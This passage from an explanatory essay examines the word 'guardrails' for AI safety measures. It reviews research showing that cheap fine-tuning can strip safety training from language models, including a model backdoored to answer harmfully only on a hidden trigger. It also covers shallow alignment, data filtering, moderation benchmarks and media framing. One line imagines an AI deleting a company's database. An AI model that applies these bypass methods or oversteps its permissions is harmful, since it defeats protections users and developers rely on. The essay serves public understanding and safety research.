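| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no harmful content, designed to weaken refusals | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting figures differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each set of examples.)

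After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to about 293 of the 330 requests, up from about 6. The researchers altered this closed model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop them, and they told the company about the problem before they published. In a brief for policymakers, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Stanford HAI, 2024), the same team said that getting around the safety training was as easy and affordable for closed models as for open ones. This is true only of closed models whose developers offer fine-tuning.

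The last two rows of the table cover Alpaca and Dolly, sets of everyday tasks that people use to make models more helpful. Fine-tuning on them still weakened the safety of both models, though much less than fine-tuning on the hostile examples did. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse. In either case, a business could lose some of the protection by accident. To adapt an example from the paper, a school that fine-tuned a chatbot on its lessons might not think to test it on anything else.

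These figures describe old models and an old version of OpenAI's service. But *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that fine-tuning could still override the safety training of newer models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Reporters described the 2023 paper in several ways. The New York Times headline, preserved in the Benton Institute's link post *Researchers Say Guardrails Built Around A.I. Systems Are Not So Sturdy* (2023), places the guardrails around the system, although the experiments changed the system internally. IT World Canada correctly gave the $0.20 figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo and wrote that even well-meaning users can bring guardrails down. DailyAI's *Simply fine-tuning LLMs can remove alignment guardrails* (2023) uses "remove" in the headline and "bypass" in the first paragraph.

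It would be unfair to blame reporters for the image of guardrails being removed, since they were repeating the researchers' own word. Qi and colleagues describe an attacker's aim as "removing their safety guardrails". In another article for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them*, they write that users with access to a model can potentially strip away its safeguards.

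### How well "removed" fits

The policy brief contains the best argument for the word "guardrails". The ten harmful examples did not overlap with the 330 test requests, and ten examples can't have taught a model about malware, fraud and nine other subjects. The model must already have been able to produce those answers, but something had been holding them back, and it mostly stopped doing so after fine-tuning. The brief concludes that fine-tuning "broadly removes the model's safety guardrails" and reveals behaviour that was already there.

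Research at Princeton University helps explain why so little further training is enough to remove safety training. *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025) describes a later paper by some of the same researchers, who found that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. If those words are a refusal, the rest naturally continues it, but the training does little to stop a model from continuing to cooperate once it has started. Fine-tuning therefore only has to change how answers begin. The researchers also trained models to recover after a bad start, which made several kinds of attack less effective, though they warned of some loss of usefulness and said that this alone would not be sufficient.

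So the safety training was shallow, and someone could undo it cheaply without damaging the rest of the model. In those respects it resembles a railing bolted to the edge of a road. But safety training is spread through the model's weights, so fine-tuning changes those weights without removing any part. Someone who compared the model's files before and after would find the same number of weights with slightly different values, and would have to test the model to learn how its behavior had changed.

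A safety test can miss a model's harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that looked almost normal on their 330 test requests, with a harmfulness rate of 4.2%. When the requests included a hidden trigger, the rate was 63.3%.

"Removed" also implies that the protection is completely gone, which fits only the most extreme results. "Weakened" would cover all of them. After training on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to only roughly a third of the harmful requests. Answers about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got worse more consistently than answers on other subjects. Mixing 100 examples of good refusals in with the 100 harmful examples reduced the harmfulness rate after training from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original 1.8%.

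Fine-tuning removes guardrails only from the copy of the model that is fine-tuned. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, they got an altered version for their own use, and ChatGPT kept refusing as before for everyone else. A headline about removing ChatGPT's guardrails could easily suggest that they were removed for all users. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's, can publish the altered copy for others to use, but the original remains available and unchanged.

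Some news reports still mix the two kinds of event. In 2026 eWeek's *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* covered a test by the Financial Times and Alice, which eWeek calls a safety group and the New York Times calls a security company. The headline uses "strip", but the article opens by saying that researchers could "bypass" the guardrails. "Strip" is more accurate, because the researchers had altered open-weight models with software made for the purpose. Metz and Hsu write that this sort of software essentially reverts the months of training that applied the guardrails. That is a slight overstatement, because an altered model can still hold a conversation and follow instructions, abilities it also learned after its first stage of training.

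### Leaving dangerous material out

If safety training leaves a dangerous ability in the model, a developer could try to avoid creating that ability by selecting the original training data more strictly. In 2023, Qi and colleagues thought this would be expensive and could reduce the range and severity of harmful answers, but could not prevent them completely, because a model may still generalise from the harmless material it has seen.

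In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text about dangerous biology, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Qi and colleagues had needed five steps to undo much of Llama-2's safety training. The two numbers measure different things, because Qi's team was weakening a trained habit while O'Brien's was trying to teach a subject. Filtering is meant to make an attacker supply the missing knowledge instead of uncovering what the model already knows. The researchers also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it into the conversation.

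Filtering probably works best for knowledge that a model could get only from a fairly small, recognisable body of text. It probably works less well for a skill such as hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming, because a model can learn much of that skill from the remaining text.

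## Studies of the language, and the dispute over the word

Nobody appears to have published a count of "guardrails" in news archives, or an experiment on what readers take the word to mean. Any claim about whether it misleads the public is therefore partly guesswork. But researchers have studied guardrails themselves, how AI companies write about safety, and how the news covers AI.

### What researchers have studied

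Only one of these studies is about guardrails. In March 2026 Sarah Ciston published an article in *AI & Society* on the guardrails of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI. Ciston used critical code studies, a method of reading software for its cultural and political meaning as well as its function. *Generating the Language of AI Harms* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research centre where Ciston had been a fellow, lists the material studied: documentation, code examples, technical reports, model designs and training data. The material covers both the companies' general-purpose models and the moderation tools they offer to other developers.

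Ciston argues that guardrails are ideological as well as technical, because they limit some conversations and promote others. For example, someone has to define hate speech, in words or examples, before a filter can block it. A close reading of this kind can show which categories a company chose, but not how often the finished chatbot applies them. It also concerns the mechanisms rather than the word reporters use for them.

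In *What is Safety?* (2026), De, Lima and Zou searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", and analysed 75 public documents, mostly blog posts and opinion pieces. The companies described responsibility for safety as shared with users, governments and civil society. They were much vaguer about accountability, meaning who has to explain and answer for harm that has happened. Google, for instance, advised governments to be cautious about changing the law on liability for AI.

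The documents are unsurprisingly full of the word "responsibility", since it was one of the search terms. But "accountability" was a search term too, which makes the documents' vagueness about it more telling. The researchers call their reading interpretive and don't claim that it applies to other companies. They discuss the companies' metaphors, such as radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft, but guardrails are not among them.

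*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. Software labelled the kinds of situation in each sentence about AI, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

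Two people also read 200 of the danger-related sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. The share of these sentences that described vague or unspecified threats roughly doubled.

Ryazanov and colleagues don't discuss "guardrails", and their method would have missed many uses of the word. They analysed only sentences that mentioned AI or ChatGPT by name, so a sentence like "Its guardrails failed" would not have counted. They also left out subscription sites, including the New York Times, and their data ends in May 2023. They offer to share the data, so somebody could easily count the word in those articles.

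The closest thing to an experiment on readers is a survey about definitions of AI, described in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). By the end, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The two most effective definitions helped people see that AI detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as a conscious being. A similar experiment could show one group a story about failed "guardrails" and another group the same story about a failed filter, then ask both groups what happened and whose fault it was.

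Opinion polls don't show what people picture when a chatbot's guardrails fail. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), for example, uses the word to mean government rules, and the poll behind it measured support for policies.

### How to test a metaphor

Philosophers can test a metaphor without surveying anyone. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) do this with "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" as words for a chatbot's factual errors. They don't discuss "guardrails", but the same test can be used on that word.

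A metaphor uses something familiar, the source, to explain something less familiar, the target. Pantsar and Fabry describe three ways a metaphor can fail. The source and target may be too different, as in "snakes are just big worms", which leaves out that a snake can kill you. There may be no workable way to match the parts of the source to the parts of the target, as they argue of "mathematics is poetry". Or the source may be unclear, as in "life is hell", since people disagree about what hell is like.

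In their view, "hallucinating" is a poor term for three reasons. Researchers define hallucination differently. It is a conscious experience, and there is no evidence that chatbots have conscious experiences. It is also a fault of perception, whereas a chatbot's error occurs in producing language.

"Guardrails" is a better metaphor. Almost everyone knows what a railing is, and people install both railings and filters to prevent harm, though both sometimes fail. The metaphor works well for a filter that checks answers, with the answer as the car, the harm as the drop, and the filter as the railing between them.

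The metaphor fits the other measures much less well. Safety training is more like a driver's habits than a railing, a system prompt is like a passenger giving directions, and a cap on the length of conversations is like closing the road after a few miles. The metaphor also fits jailbreaks badly, because engineers build roadside guardrails mainly for drivers who want to stay on the road, whereas a person who writes a jailbreak is trying to leave it.

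The main trouble with "guardrails" is that it refers to too many things. Pantsar and Fabry don't include this among the three faults they identify, but they allow that there may be others.

They also answer the objection that this is only a matter of words. One reply is that some people may take the metaphor literally and believe that a chatbot has perceptions or beliefs. That worry is reasonable for "hallucinating", but nobody is likely to take "guardrail" literally. They also ask what a metaphor adds that a plain word such as "inaccurate" would not, and a reporter could ask the same about "guardrail" when the plain word is "filter".

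### Is the word good enough?

Staff at dxw, a digital agency, argued on Slack about the word "guardrails". dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* sets out both sides.

The defenders pointed out that real guardrails aren't perfectly safe either. People can climb over balcony railings, and motorway barriers corrode or give way in a crash, so the word doesn't imply that nothing can get through. It is also in the dictionary, and engineers, lawyers and politicians already use it. For someone skimming the news, it conveys the main point, that a company had tried to prevent something and it happened anyway.

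Even people who campaign for more careful language about AI use the word "guardrails". Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, ask writers to stop describing chatbots as if they were human, because such descriptions draw attention away from the companies that make them. Yet they write, without objecting to the term, that users find ways around the guardrails developers put up.

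The comparison with real barriers addresses only the complaint that the word promises too much. It doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the company trained the model badly, switched off a filter or never had one. Even if it is too late to get rid of the word, as dxw's defenders said, a reporter can still add a few words about which measure failed, and the precise term is often no longer than the vague one.

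Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's sentence suggests that the word "guardrails" does little harm when it is clear who did what. Their sentence names developers, who put up guardrails, and users, who get around them.

### Does it give false assurance?

dxw's critics of the word worried about their clients. A physical barrier is predictable, and when it fails people can usually see where and why. An AI guardrail may be only a polite instruction in a prompt, or a second AI that checks the first. Neither guarantees anything, and the chance of failure is often unknown. A client who hears that a system has guardrails may believe that the bad outcome can't happen, and then an AI deletes the company's database.

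Test results support the technical half of this argument, since systems that could all be called "guardrails" performed very differently. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by chatbots in real use, compares 11 moderation systems on 68 harmful cases. The weakest, Perspective, caught 7 of them. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 8, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught 33. The best result came from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model instructed to look for unsafe content, which caught 61 and raised 5 false alarms. A system called LLMGuard caught 52 but raised 35 false alarms.

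(Some of the low scores reflect coverage. The instructions for GPT-4o included business problems such as unauthorised promises to customers, which a filter for abusive language would not look for.)

The psychological half of the argument has much less support. Many people encounter the word in stories like those about Bing and Grok, where the guardrails have just failed, and such stories are unlikely to reassure them. The New York Times has told readers that many guardrails are closer to suggestions. The risk of false reassurance is probably greater in sales material, where the word appears without any mention of failure.

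Research on other wording also suggests that an effect on readers shouldn't be assumed. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, warn that human-like descriptions of AI encourage misplaced trust. But Ryazanov et al. report that when the same two researchers and two colleagues asked members of the public about such descriptions in 2024, the human-like wording did not necessarily make people trust the technology more. "Guardrails" might have a different effect, but that would need to be tested.

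The critics' description also doesn't fit every measure. A limit of five questions per conversation always stops the sixth, unless the software has a bug. The word "guardrails" gives false assurance only if people think that measures that make bad answers less likely are as dependable as such a limit.

### Does it hide who decides?

A railing along a cliff needs no justification, because almost nobody wants to fall off. Calling a restriction on a chatbot a "guardrail" suggests that people agree just as widely about where the danger is, when often they don't.

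*Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation models, is about one such disagreement, over reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves. One of the models, Google's ShieldGemma, estimates the probability that a piece of text breaks a written policy supplied with it. The audit used 50% as the dividing line. People have to write the policy and choose the dividing line. People also chose the 14 hazard categories that Meta's LlamaGuard 3 uses, though they were a broader group than one company's staff, with members from industry, universities, government policy and civil society.

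Writers with very different politics object to leaving such choices to companies. De and colleagues, who draw on feminist scholarship and criticise corporate power, warn that the companies selling AI are also defining what counts as safe. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation, published an article whose author fears that whoever controls chatbots' answers will be able to shape what society thinks. The author wants companies to disclose their guardrails. The Society takes no position.

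In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, the philosopher Kevin Mills (2024) proposes a limit on the companies' authority. He accepts only two reasons for a guardrail: to prevent accidental misuse, and to stop people from violating others' rights, by means proportionate to the threat. A filter against recipes for toxic gas would easily meet this standard, but a ban on rude jokes about politicians probably would not. Mills accepts that some misuse would follow from this liberty.

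The best reply is that the word has not stopped people from arguing about these choices. Gemini's pictures of black Vikings caused a national row about Google's values, and reporters used "guardrails" throughout. Some restrictions also fit the comparison to a guardrail at a cliff edge. The Federalist Society article accepts that few people object to stopping a chatbot from recommending suicide. Calling every restriction "censorship" would be no more neutral than calling it a "guardrail".

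Companies' secrecy about their restrictions probably hides more from the public than the word "guardrails" does. The Federalist Society article criticizes companies for not publishing their guardrails, though it acknowledges that publishing them makes them easier to evade. Virginia could quote Grok's system prompt in its lawsuit because xAI publishes it, and that gave the public more to argue about than a different word would have. Still, when people disagree about a restriction, readers are more likely to ask who made it if a report calls it "Google's rule on pictures of people" instead of "guardrails".

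### One headline, rewritten five ways

An invented headline, "Chatbot's guardrails fail", could describe any of the five kinds of failure illustrated earlier with the example of a supermarket's chatbot.

| What happened | Rewritten headline | What the reader learns | Who appears responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone got around a measure | "Customer tricks supermarket chatbot into giving toxic gas recipe" | The chatbot had some protection, and a person worked to defeat it | The customer |
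| Someone removed a measure | "Supermarket switched off chatbot's safety filter to save time" | The protection existed until the company gave it up | The supermarket |
| Nobody put a measure in | "Supermarket launched chatbot with no safety filter" | There was no filter to fail | The supermarket |
| The measure did not cover the situation | "Supermarket chatbot's safety filter works only in English" | Customers who write in Polish don't have the same protection | Whoever chose and tested the filter |
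| The measure itself caused the bad result | "Safety filter blocks chatbot's warning about bleach and ammonia" | A measure meant to protect customers put one in danger | Whoever set up the filter |

The original headline mentions no person or company. Bender and Inie criticise sentences that make an AI system the main actor, because these obscure the people who build and use it. They recommend saying who is using the system and for what. The first three rewritten headlines come close to this. The last two still have a filter as their subject, because the important decision came long before the incident and a reporter would have to find out who made it.

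On the first day, a reporter often won't know which explanation is right. If the only evidence is a screenshot of the recipe, the headline "Supermarket chatbot gives customer toxic gas recipe" is better than any guess about the cause. It is also more informative than "Chatbot's guardrails fail", because it includes what the chatbot produced.

A precise headline can also favor one side. In the dispute over Grok's images, the company would prefer the headline about a customer's trick, and Virginia's attorney general would prefer one about missing safeguards. Until the courts decide, a reporter can be specific by naming the accuser, as in "Virginia says Musk's companies released image tool without proper safeguards".
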